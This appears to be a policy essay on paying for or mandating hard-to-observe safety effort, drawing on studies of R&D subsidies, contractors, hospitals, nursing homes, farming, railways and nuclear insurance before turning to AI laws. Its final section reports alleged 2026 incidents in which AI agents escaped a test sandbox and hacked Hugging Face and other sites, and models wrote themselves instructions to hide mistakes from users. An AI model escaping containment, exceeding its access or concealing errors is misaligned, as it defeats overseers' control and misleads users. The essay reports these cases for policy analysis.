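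Some of the drop could be innocent, since firms might start to record research they had previously overlooked, or actually move money from administration into research. The researchers therefore treat the drop as descriptive evidence and use a model of firms' choices to estimate how much relabelling took place. They fitted the model to large firms, which do more than 80 percent of the R&D. They estimate that, on average, relabelling accounts for 24.2 percent of the R&D that participating firms report, with a range from 4.3 percent for a firm at the tenth percentile to 42.3 percent for one at the ninetieth. Firms with few promising research projects relabel the most.

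Relabelling makes up a much larger share of the increase in reported R&D than of the total. The median participating firm raised its real R&D by 16.4 percent. If a typical large firm reports R&D equal to 3 percent of sales and 24.2 percent of that is relabelled, its real R&D is 2.27 percent of sales, up from about 1.95 percent without the programme. Its reported R&D has risen by 1.05 percentage points, but its real R&D has risen by only 0.32. This estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median, but it suggests that around 70 percent of the reported increase was relabelling. An official who relied on the reported figures would think the programme had raised R&D by more than three times as much as it did.

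A tax credit for AI safety would probably lead to relabelling at least as serious as China's. Chinese auditors only had to tell research from office costs, which is easier than telling safety research from capability research. At the Chinese rate of relabelling, a 20 percent credit on claimed spending would cost the government 26 cents for every dollar of real safety research, including research the company would have done anyway.

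Chen and colleagues simulated larger tax cuts and found that they drew in firms with worse research opportunities, which relabelled more. They also compared the threshold with an ordinary tax credit on every yuan of R&D. The credit works better when relabelling is difficult, but a threshold may work better when it is easy, because fewer firms claim and auditors can examine each of them more closely. That advantage would mostly disappear in frontier AI, where auditors would have only a handful of companies to examine under either design. A threshold would also give a developer no reason to do more once it had qualified.

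A subsidy can be worthwhile despite relabelling. In the researchers' simulations, the programme lowers welfare if research benefits only the firm that does it. It breaks even if doubling the average firm's R&D raises other firms' productivity by 6.9 percent, and many studies find larger spillovers. Safety research also has spillovers, so a credit could be worth having even if much of the money went to relabelled work. The government would still do better to subsidise something harder to fake.

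### Insulation fitted on a Friday

A company may do the work it claims to do, but do it badly. From 2006 to 2012, a utility in Gainesville, Florida, paid rebates to households that improved their homes' energy efficiency through approved contractors. Giraudet, Houde and Maher, in *Moral Hazard and the Energy Efficiency Gap*, used 2,936 of these projects to look for poor workmanship that the customer could not see.

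They had the households' energy bills but no records of the quality of the work, so they divided the projects in two ways. The first was by how easily a customer could judge the work. Few people can tell whether a contractor has insulated an attic or sealed the air ducts properly, but most notice if a new air conditioner doesn't cool the house. The second was by day of the week. Studies of construction and other work suggest that productivity drops on Fridays, when workers are tired or in a hurry to leave. They can cut corners on those days only if the customer can't spot a bad job.

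Jobs that were easy to judge saved about 6 percent of a household's energy whether contractors did them on a Friday or earlier in the week. Jobs that were hard to judge also saved about 6 percent if done from Monday to Thursday, but almost nothing if done on a Friday. Friday jobs had similar prices and forecast savings to the others, so contractors were not just leaving the small jobs until last.

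The statistical evidence is moderate. A gap this large between the two kinds of job would arise by chance about 5 percent of the time, and testing every weekday gave the researchers several chances to find one. But they had a reason to expect the effect on Fridays, and it appeared only in the work where they expected it. The method misses any corner-cutting that is equally common every day, so it may understate the problem.

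Hard-to-judge jobs saved 0.47 megawatt-hours a year less than engineers had forecast. Without the Friday effect, the shortfall was 0.27. Giraudet and colleagues describe this as a 70 percent reduction, but it is about 43 percent. The shortfall is roughly 70 percent larger with the Friday effect than without it. The remaining shortfall may come from overly optimistic forecasts, which Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram thought were the main problem in Michigan.

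The researchers then simulated two remedies. The first is a kind of outcome-based payment, in which the contractor pays part of the customer's electricity bill in return for an upfront premium. This gives the contractor a reason to do good work even where nobody can see it. But it also makes electricity cheaper for the customer, who then runs the air conditioner more, so the contractor's best share of the bill is only 16 percent on average. The second remedy is a minimum standard of workmanship, enforced by inspection. The table shows the simulated gain per household compared with no work on the home.

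| | Ignoring harm from carbon dioxide | Counting that harm |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | $10 | $20 |
| Contractor pays part of the bill | $150 | −$133 |
| Customer can observe quality perfectly | $488 | $634 |

Before inspection costs, the best standard comes very close to the last row. An audit of this kind of work costs $347 on average in the United States. Subtracting that leaves about $140 if carbon dioxide is ignored, slightly less than the payment scheme achieves. If carbon dioxide is counted, it leaves about $290, whereas the payment scheme does harm.

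These results depend on an inspector being able to see what the customer cannot. An expert can check the insulation in an attic, so a $347 inspection reveals effort that would otherwise stay hidden. Nobody can check as reliably how thoroughly a developer has searched an AI model for dangerous abilities. For AI, the standard would therefore lose much of its advantage, and payment for results would look better by comparison.

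But payment for results has a similar side effect in AI. If a developer had to pay for all the harm its model caused, companies that build products on the model would have less reason to be careful. As with the electricity bill, it may be best to leave customers with part of the cost when their behaviour also affects the result.

A regulator could use the Florida method to look for cuts in safety effort at AI companies that it cannot observe directly. Developers are under the most pressure just before a launch. If back-checks like Gujarat's found more missed problems in tests from the last week before a launch, but only in tests that outsiders find hard to judge, the company probably put less effort into those tests.

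### A compulsory checklist for surgeons

A mandate on visible effort can have little effect if the benefit depends on how people carry it out. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist asks the operating team to stop at set points and confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the number of sponges. Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested it in eight hospitals around the world. After the hospitals introduced it, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients, and complications from 11 to 7 percent. The study compared patients before and after the change, without assigning the checklist at random, so other improvements at the same time could have exaggerated the measured benefit.

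In 2010, Ontario, Canada, began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared operations at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with those in the three months after, more than 200,000 operations in all.

| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
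|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals (2009 study) | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario (2014 study) | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The results are consistent with a fall in deaths of up to about 20 percent, which would be worthwhile, but not with the near-halving found in the earlier study.

In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the most likely explanation for its result was that surgical teams had not really used the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in nearly all operations, but a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is already operating. The hospitals in the 2009 study had volunteered and had help training their staff. On this view, the checklist works, and the Ontario result shows only that teams need time and support to adopt it properly.

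That may be a good defence of the checklist, but it does little to justify the mandate. If a reporting duty produces little more than ticked boxes, a government should expect that result when it imposes one. Other explanations are also possible. Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, and its hospitals may already have been following most of the steps on the checklist.

The closest parallel for AI is a law requiring developers to run a named test and report having done so. Compliance could approach 100 percent without anyone looking harder for problems. The Ontario figures suggest that hidden effort stayed about the same and that the visible effort added little on its own. They do not show that the mandate crowded out other care, since deaths and complications did not rise.

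### Child-care standards and closures

Mandates can also drive firms out of the market. American states have changed their standards for child-care centres at different times. In *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care in Child Care Markets* (2011), Hotz and Xiao compared local markets before and after a state tightened its rules with markets where the rules stayed the same. States that tighten their rules may differ in other ways, such as having richer parents who demand better care. Hotz and Xiao controlled for differences that stay constant over time, but not for every difference that changes along with the rules.

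Lowering the maximum number of infants per staff member by one reduced the number of childcare centres by about a tenth, with no clear improvement in quality. Requiring centre directors to have one more year of education reduced the number of centres by 3 to 4 percent, but more of the remaining centres earned accreditation from a professional body, which was the researchers' measure of quality. Closures were concentrated in poorer areas and improvements in richer ones.

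The staffing limit is easier to check than the requirement for directors' education, since an inspector only has to count people, but it drove out more centres and brought less benefit. An inspector can also check a director's education, which may improve many things the inspector never sees, such as how the centre trains its staff. An AI regulator might get more from requiring a qualified and independent head of safety than from requiring a minimum number of safety staff, although two rules in one industry are weak evidence for a general pattern.

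The number of closures does not show how many children lost a place, because the surviving centres may have expanded. It also does not show what happened to the children who did lose one. If their parents turned to uninspected informal care, the rule could have made some children less safe even though it improved the centres it covered.

The leading AI companies have far more money than a child-care centre in a poor neighbourhood, so a similar standard is less likely to close them. Small developers are at greater risk of closing. If the fixed cost of compliance drove them out, their customers might move to a larger and more careful company, or download a free model and run it with no safeguards. The effect on safety would depend largely on which option the customers chose.

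## Industries that combined payments with mandates

To learn whether the payment and the mandate in a package reinforce each other, a researcher would ideally compare firms that face the payment, the mandate, both or neither. If each alone prevented 10 accidents, a package that prevented 25 would show that they reinforce each other, while one that prevented 12 would show that they mostly duplicate each other. None of the evaluations of the five American packages below makes this full comparison, though one comes close to making half of it.

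| Industry | Payment | Duty or penalty | Visible effort | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | Public money earmarked for wages | Minimum hours of care | Staff hours per resident | Taxpayers and the homes |
| Hospital records | Bonuses for adopting electronic records | Lower public payments for hospitals that do not | Use of a certified system | Taxpayers first, then hospitals that lag |
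| Farm conservation | Farm support that exists for other reasons | Loss of that support | An approved plan for erodible fields | Farmers pay for conservation, taxpayers for the support |
| Train control | Grants and loans, mainly for passenger railways | Installation by a deadline | Miles of equipped track | Freight companies, passengers and taxpayers |
| Nuclear power | A cap on liability | Federal safety rules and compulsory insurance | Whatever inspectors can check at the plant | Operators, with the public exposed to the largest losses |

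### Hours of care in nursing homes

American nursing homes get much of their money from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. To raise staffing, states have set minimum hours of care, given homes Medicaid money that they must pass on to care workers as wages, or done both. In 2021, 39 states had minimums, according to Bowblis and Brunt (2024), in *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?*

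Minimum staffing standards raise staffing in nursing homes, but homes choose the cheapest way to meet them. *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (Chen and Grabowski, 2015) found that standards in California and Ohio raised nursing hours per resident by 5 percent on average. The standards counted an aide's hour the same as a registered nurse's and ignored indirect care staff, such as housekeepers. Homes therefore used more aides relative to professional nurses and cut indirect care staff.

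Suppose an aide costs $20 an hour and a nurse $45, and a home provides 2 hours of aides' time and 1 hour of nurses' time per resident per day. If a new rule requires 3.2 hours in total, the home can comply without spending more on staff by cutting 0.16 hours of nurses' time and adding 0.36 hours of aides' time.

Residents still seem to have gained overall from the extra hours, despite the shift towards less skilled staff. Chen and Grabowski found that citations for severe deficiencies fell and that some conditions requiring intensive nursing improved.

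The earmarked payments, known as wage pass-throughs, had a smaller effect. Feng, Lee and colleagues (2010) followed homes from 1996 to 2004 as states adopted pass-throughs, and concluded that the payments could raise aides' hours, at least in the short term. *Staffing subsidies and the quality of care in nursing homes* finds that staffing rose by about 1 percent on average and that pressure ulcers worsened slightly less often. Staffing rose by 2.7 percent in homes with few Medicaid patients, although those homes presumably got less of the money. Homes that depended on Medicaid may have spent the money on wages they would have paid anyway.

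It is also uncertain how much of the money reached the workers. *The effect of Medicaid wage pass-through programs on the wages of direct care workers* found that workers in states with pass-throughs earned up to 12 percent more, but this gain does not appear when the same workers are followed over time.

Nursing homes also choose cheaper staff when a state pays them more without conditions. Feng, Grabowski and Intrator (2008) found that higher Medicaid rates raised total staffing but reduced registered nurses' hours. In 2022, Illinois tied a large part of its Medicaid payments to each home's actual staffing. *Health Impacts of Nursing Home Staffing* (Olenski, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes this reform as an attempt to raise staffing at homes that serve Medicaid patients. Staffing rose substantially, again mostly in lower-paid roles, whereas a rate increase without this condition had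 no detectable effect.

The 5 percent from mandates and the 1 percent from pass-throughs come from different states and years, and a larger subsidy might have done more. These figures therefore do not show that mandates work better than pass-throughs, or what the two achieve together.

The usual argument for combining payments with mandates is that nursing homes could not otherwise afford to comply. *Medicaid payment rates and nursing home staffing levels across ownership types* notes that Medicaid often pays less than care costs, and warns that homes may be unable to meet higher minimums without more money. California's experience partly supports this. In 2018 the state raised its minimum from 3.2 to 3.5 hours of care per resident per day and added a minimum of 2.4 hours for aides. Staffing rose by 4.8 percent compared with neighbouring states, but Bowblis and Brunt found that only about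 70 percent of homes met the new requirement for aides.

Werner and colleagues studied state staffing mandates for nursing homes between 2010 and 2023 and found that staffing rose, with minimal effects on finances and closures, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Most homes can apparently afford the minimums that states have set, although those that don't meet them may be the poorest.

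In April 2024 the federal government issued the first national minimum for nursing home staffing, according to Rauscher, Graham and Moffett in *What to Know About Nursing Home Staffing Minimums*. It required 3.48 hours of care per resident per day, including 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides (*Exploring the Relationship Between Nursing Staff and Family Members’ Appraisal*). The separate minimum for registered nurses would have limited the substitution that Chen and Grabowski found. But the rule came without a matching increase in Medicaid payments, and its staffing requirements never took effect. In 2025 a federal court struck them down, Congress blocked their enforcement until 2034, and the agency that wrote them repealed them. A Senate bill would restore them, but Penn LDI reports stiff opposition from the industry and from Republicans.

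A government can also weaken a staffing minimum without lowering the total hours required. Florida required 3.6 hours of care a day, including 2.5 from aides. In 2022 it kept the total at 3.6 but cut the aides' part to 2 hours and let other staff, such as feeding assistants, supply 0.6 hours (Peterson and Jester, 2025, *Reducing minimum direct care staffing requirements in Florida nursing homes*).

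AI developers would respond the same way to a rule that required 1,000 hours of safety testing if an hour from a contractor following a script counted as much as an hour from a biological weapons specialist. Paying for the hours would not fix this, because developers would still have a reason to buy the cheapest ones.

### Electronic records in hospitals

The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009 offered hospitals bonuses from 2011 for using a certified electronic record system in specified ways. From late 2014, hospitals that did not do so received lower payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. The incentives for hospitals and other providers cost $27 billion, according to the American Hospital Association (2017).

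Adler-Milstein and Jha compared hospitals eligible for the bonuses with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports that 3.2 percent of eligible hospitals adopted electronic records each year before the incentives and 14.2 percent did afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, the rate rose from 0.1 to 3.3 percent. Subtracting the second increase from the first gives an effect of about 7.8 percentage points a year.

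This is a large effect, but general hospitals differ from psychiatric ones and might have adopted the technology faster as it improved, even without the money.

The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the bonus from that of the penalty. Congress announced both in 2009, so a hospital that adopted in 2012 may have wanted the bonus, feared the later penalty, or both. The University of Michigan quotes Adler-Milstein as saying that the findings reinforce the idea that "incentives work". The findings do support that idea, but they don't show that the government needed to spend $27 billion, because announcing the penalty early might have achieved part of the result for much less.

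Adler-Milstein said in the university's release, which Medical Xpress republished, that the money might not feel well spent yet but would in a decade, as people continued to improve the systems.

Patient safety depends on how a hospital sets up its electronic health record system, which is much harder for officials to check than whether it has one. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (Classen et al., 2020) reports results from a test in which hospitals enter dangerous prescriptions for imaginary patients. The systems gave suitable warnings for about 54 percent of these prescriptions in 2009 and 66 percent in 2018, so they still missed about a third after nearly a decade of payments and penalties. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show how much of the improvement HITECH caused.

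Certification was also vulnerable to cheating. In 2017 the software company eClinicalWorks paid $155 million to settle US government claims, including an allegation that it had programmed in only the 16 drug codes it needed to pass a certification test. An AI developer that knew the questions in a certification test could similarly train its model to pass, and would have more reason to do so if a large subsidy depended on the certificate.

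### Farm support that depends on erosion control

Since 1985, farmers who grow crops on highly erodible land without an approved plan to protect the soil have risked losing most of their federal farm support. Farmers who do without the support can ignore the rule, but it still reaches most of the land because farms with commodity payments or subsidized crop insurance held 93 percent of cultivated cropland in 2012 (Claassen, Bowman and colleagues, 2017, *Conservation Compliance*).

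This design needs little new public money because the government would pay the support anyway. The condition only gives farmers another reason to take care.

Erosion on American cropland fell by about 40 percent between 1982 and 1997. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service (2004) attributed about 25 percent of that reduction to the compliance provisions. Claassen (2006), in *Compliance Provisions for Soil and Wetland Conservation*, treats this share, 295 million tons of soil a year, as an upper limit.

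The 2017 study by Claassen and colleagues made a better comparison, between erodible land in fields that the condition covers and similar land in fields that it doesn't. The condition applies to a field if at least a third of it, or at least 50 acres, is highly erodible, so some erodible land is exempt because there is too little of it in the field. On land prone to water erosion, soil loss fell by 6.6 tons per acre a year in covered fields and by 3.9 tons in exempt ones. The researchers credit the condition with the 2.7-ton difference, or about 41 percent of the fall in covered fields. The gains lasted until at least 2012.

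On land prone to wind erosion, the study found no statistically significant difference in erosion reduction between covered fields and other fields. Erosion fell by 2.3 tons per acre in other fields and by either 3.8 tons (according to the study's summary) or 3.2 tons (according to its main text) in covered fields.

The estimate for water erosion could be wrong in either direction. Farmers who bought equipment or learned a new method for a covered field may have also used it on other fields, which would make the condition look less effective than it was. But covered fields contain more erodible land, and their owners may have had more to gain from protecting the soil even without the condition.

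Of the five cases, this one comes closest to comparing a package with one of its parts. Both groups of fields were on land that qualified for the main farm payments, but only one group had to meet the condition, so the 2.7 tons roughly measure the effect of adding a condition to the payment. The study does not show what a legal duty alone would have achieved.

Enforcement appeared weak. Claassen and colleagues cite figures showing that officials checked only 0.3 to 1.3 percent of the land each year between 1997 and 2006, and they could impose penalties smaller than the loss of all support. If a farm received $20,000 a year and faced a 1 percent chance of an inspection that would cost it a year's support, its expected loss would be only $200, too little to justify much spending on conservation. Farmers may have overestimated the risk or feared losing several years of support. Some may also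 have preferred the new methods, since ploughing less saves fuel and time.

After Congress extended the condition to crop insurance subsidies in 2014, farmers had to file a form certifying that they complied. The Department of Agriculture reported a certification rate of 98.2 percent in July 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015). Even such a high rate of declared compliance is poor evidence of how farmers treat their soil.

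The government also had to moderate the standard to keep farmers in business. It first considered requiring them to reduce erosion to the level soil can tolerate in the long term. It dropped this idea partly because of doubts about the science and partly because, as the USDA Economic Research Service explains, the cost would have made crops unprofitable on much of the land.

The condition's strength depends on how much support each farm would lose, and the government did not design most farm support to control erosion. In a scenario with medium crop prices, Claassen and colleagues estimate that the support is clearly large enough to cover the cost of compliance on only 27 percent of the land in highly erodible fields. About 10 percent of the land in those fields is on farms with no support to lose. Commodity payments also shrink when crop prices are high, which is when ploughing fragile land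 is most profitable. Crop insurance subsidies rise with prices and partly offset this.

An AI version could make government contracts or free public compute conditional on safety work. Smaller developers and university laboratories that relied on public compute would have a strong reason to comply. The largest developers have less to lose, so a government that has little they need cannot get much from them this way. Gan's 14.8 percent safety floor would have cost Anthropic about $540 million a quarter, so the company would accept such a condition for the money alone only if the contract brought in more than $2 billion a year in profit.

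### Automatic braking on the railways

In September 2008, a commuter train near Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks, Congress required railways to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or the most toxic chemicals. The system stops a train if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast.

As the deadline approached, most railways were far from ready. Several freight companies announced that they would bar passenger trains from their tracks and stop carrying toxic chemicals rather than break the law. Congress then extended the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that had made enough progress. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, announced in December 2020 that the system was operating on all of the roughly 57,500 miles of railway that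 required it.

The delay contributed to eight deaths in May 2015, when a passenger train derailed on a curve in Philadelphia where the system was not yet working. Freight companies spent more than $10 billion on the system, and the regulator had estimated that its costs would be about 20 times its safety benefits.

Most of the federal help came late and went to passenger railways. In 2015, New York's transport authority received a $967 million loan, and Congress set aside $199 million in grants for commuter lines.

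No study compares similar railways with and without this help, but one clue is that the freight companies also missed the first deadline, even though they were profitable and could pay for the system themselves. They had to develop equipment that would work on one another's trains, obtain radio frequencies and buy from a small number of suppliers. The communications regulator also held up thousands of radio masts while it worked out how to review their effects on historic and tribal sites. More money could have done little about most of these problems.

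Money probably mattered more for commuter lines, which relied on public budgets. But the grants arrived seven years after the mandate, so the record does not show what grants and a mandate could have achieved together from the start. Earlier funding for shared development and testing might have helped every railway.

A law that required AI developers to detect deception in their models by a fixed date would face the same difficulty, since nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. If every developer missed the date, the government would have to extend it or shut down the whole industry. The freight companies' threat suggests that the government would extend the date.

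### How insurers came to inspect nuclear plants

When nuclear power began in the United States, electricity companies were reluctant to build plants because they could not get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance, made clear who would be liable for an accident and capped total liability. The cap was in effect a subsidy, since victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above it. Insurers pooled their money to form American Nuclear Insurers, which covers harm to the public. These arrangements operated alongside federal safety rules.

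In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Companies that ran nuclear plants realized that a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. An insurer owned by its customers requires them to join the institute and uses the institute's inspections to help set their premiums.

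These insurers look at more than the equipment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adds a surcharge for plants it rates as riskier. The paper's author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI. The nuclear insurer's ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry's institute usually keeps private. These correlations suggest that the inspections detect real differences between plants, but they don't prove that the surcharges make plants safer.

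The insurers may also have judged the overall danger better than the government. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operating one reactor, while the latest official estimate was once in 20,000 years. A later study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But the 1981 study appeared two years after Three Mile Island, so the insurers had an advantage if their premiums already reflected that accident.

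Every American plant is subject to the whole package, so comparing plants cannot show what each part contributes. The accident at Three Mile Island happened when plants already had federal rules, capped liability and a commercial insurer, but no peer inspections. Trout takes this as a sign that mutual insurers are better than commercial ones at solving problems an industry shares. The evidence is weak, because the accident also led to stricter government regulation and changed how operators thought about safety.

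Peer pressure also depended on the federal regulator's power to revoke licences, without which a badly run company could have ignored its peers. In one case, the institute brought about the removal of a plant owner's two top executives by passing damaging information to the regulator.

### When an insurer looks for hidden effort

Insurance can make moral hazard worse, because a company that no longer pays for accidents has less reason to prevent them. Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer's monitoring more than offsets this effect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* identifies several conditions that make this more likely.

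How closely an insurer studies a customer depends partly on the size of the policy. An insurer with thousands of small customers cannot afford to study each of them, but it may send engineers to a customer that could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. The kind of risk matters too. When losses are small and frequent, an insurer can set a rough price, wait for claims and adjust. It can't do this when the first claim might bankrupt it, so it has to investigate beforehand.

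Specialist insurers know more about what to look for, and mutuals have another advantage because their customers share the savings from fewer accidents. A single insurer for a whole industry also has more reason to pay for safety research, since no competitor can use the results to win its customers.

The legal rules determine what the insurer does with its knowledge. An insurer wants to pay out less, which it can do by preventing harm or by making harm harder to prove. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hid damaging information about their clients' security. Hiding evidence of carelessness is less useful under strict liability, because a company must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was.

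A premium that ignores risk does not improve safety. The US fund that pays for oil spills has received most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel, so careful and careless oil companies pay the same rate. Closer monitoring can improve safety where premiums respond to it. In one study, American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became 30 percent safer.

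### Would insurers monitor AI developers?

Trout argues that a broad requirement for AI companies to carry insurance would achieve little. If it covered many firms and many small harms, with policies of about $100 million, insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever they could and wait for claims. The largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries, so no outsider would examine them.

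He proposes instead that only the few leading developers should have to buy insurance from an outside insurer against specific catastrophes, such as a biological weapons attack. Each policy would cover at least $2 billion. The developers could form a mutual, and if they refused, the government could compel insurers to create a joint fund that would charge the developers more.

Trout reports from conversations with insurers that policies of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6 to 10 percent of the cover each year. If the 10 percent rate also applied to $2 billion of cover, the annual premium would be $200 million. The developers could afford that, since it is about 1 percent of Anthropic's computing costs at the early 2026 rate. An insurer with $2 billion at stake would have a reason to examine how seriously a developer searched for dangerous abilities, and it could require access to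 staff and internal records as a condition of cover.

The more difficult problem is that the insurer might not understand what it found. Nuclear engineers know a good deal about what a well-run plant looks like, and plants change slowly. AI developers release new models every few months, and even they are unsure how to test them. Trout concedes that insurers would struggle to judge each company's risk and might have to base premiums on rough signs such as the size of its operations. Such a premium gives a company a reason to do less of a risky activity, but little reason to do it more carefully. The insurer could still refuse to cover a developer that lacked particular safeguards, but that would again reward only visible effort.

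Competition between developers is another obstacle. American electricity companies mostly served separate areas when they began inspecting one another's plants, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. An AI developer that agreed to such inspections would let its closest rivals learn about its newest model. A mutual could employ its own inspectors and keep their findings confidential, but those inspectors would need to know about as much as the developers' own staff, who are scarce and very well paid.

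An insurer that pays at most $2 billion has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond that amount, just as a developer has none to prevent losses beyond its assets. Nuclear insurance has the same gap, and the federal regulator sets safety rules for the accidents that no policy could cover.

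## What present AI laws, grants and disclosures show

As of December 2026, the laws that apply to frontier AI developers mainly require them to publish documents and report certain accidents, and public money for AI safety goes mostly to researchers outside the companies. Developers face much lighter oversight than American nuclear plants, which are subject to federal safety rules, compulsory insurance and inspections by their peers.

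### What the rules require

American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills cover subjects including deepfakes and biased decision-making systems. California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at frontier developers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI considers required transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

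California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains that these large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover matters such as how the company tests for dangerous abilities, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft. Large developers must also publish the results of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

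SB 53 legally requires developers to keep their published promises, but each developer chooses what to promise. A developer can also change its promises later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that expects strict enforcement therefore has a reason to promise little. The law sets no standard for how hard a developer must search for dangerous abilities, so it does not cover most of the effort that regulators cannot observe.

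According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's supporters made changes to meet opponents' concerns, including dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

California has since returned to auditing, with two laws its governor recently signed. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. These laws should make it easier to find a qualified auditor, but requiring developers to use one is still a proposal. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations for state-written safety standards, compulsory independent testing throughout training and deployment, and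 a power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

The European Union's AI Act prescribes more of the process, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Effort it reaches |
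|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Disclosure, and any process the developer has promised |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed | Independent audit, by creating qualified auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Disclosure and process |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | Disclosure, process and independent audit |
| EU AI Act | In force | Disclosure and process |
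| White House accord | Voluntary | Process and independent audit |

None of these rules pays or penalizes developers according to a measured safety result. The White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls and audits, but it is nonbinding (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026), so a company can sign it and then do nothing without breaking any law.

California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, less than Anthropic spends on computing in half an hour at the rate Gan reports. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or $900 million for a company with a turnover of $30 billion. In the toy model, a fine deters a violation only if it exceeds what the company saves by breaking the rule, divided by the chance that the regulator catches it. California's fine might be enough to make a developer publish a document on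 time, but it is far too small to make one delay a profitable model. The bad publicity from a violation could cost the company more than the fine.

### Serious incidents that developers did not have to report

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports allegations that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. California said the attack did not meet the threshold for a report under SB 53, the state's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

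The reason is probably that most of the law's reporting categories require serious harm. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, lists theft of or tampering with a model that leads to injury or damage, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists another category, in which a model deceives its own developer to get around safety controls, and this is the only one that can apply before anyone is hurt.

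Regulators learn little about how careful a company is by requiring it to report harm, because a careless developer can go years without a disaster. Near misses are more common and more informative. The Hugging Face attack was a near miss, since the same failure of containment could have let the agents attack a hospital.

California learned of more such failures by subpoenaing OpenAI in October, and it sued the company in November. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had made public. These are OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the case. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. KPBS reports that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems broke into places they should not have.

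The subpoena may not have revealed everything. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying that the extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency". OpenAI disputes that it is secretive and points to the technical and independent reports it has published.

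Developers have much discretion over whether to disclose incidents below the legal threshold. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site, and company officials knew but chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting in NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. OpenAI later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software package collection, only after outsiders had reported them.

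In mid-September, OpenAI began publishing regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, the company had discovered several of the problems in the first batch on May 25, about 16 weeks before it published them, and another on July 9. In the July case, models had written instructions to themselves to hide mistakes from users.

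OpenAI now aims to disclose incidents much faster, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Its deadlines are 6 business days for cases that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, particularly those involving other companies, can take longer, and they are likely to include the most serious incidents. The deadlines are voluntary, so OpenAI can drop them if disclosure starts to hurt the company.

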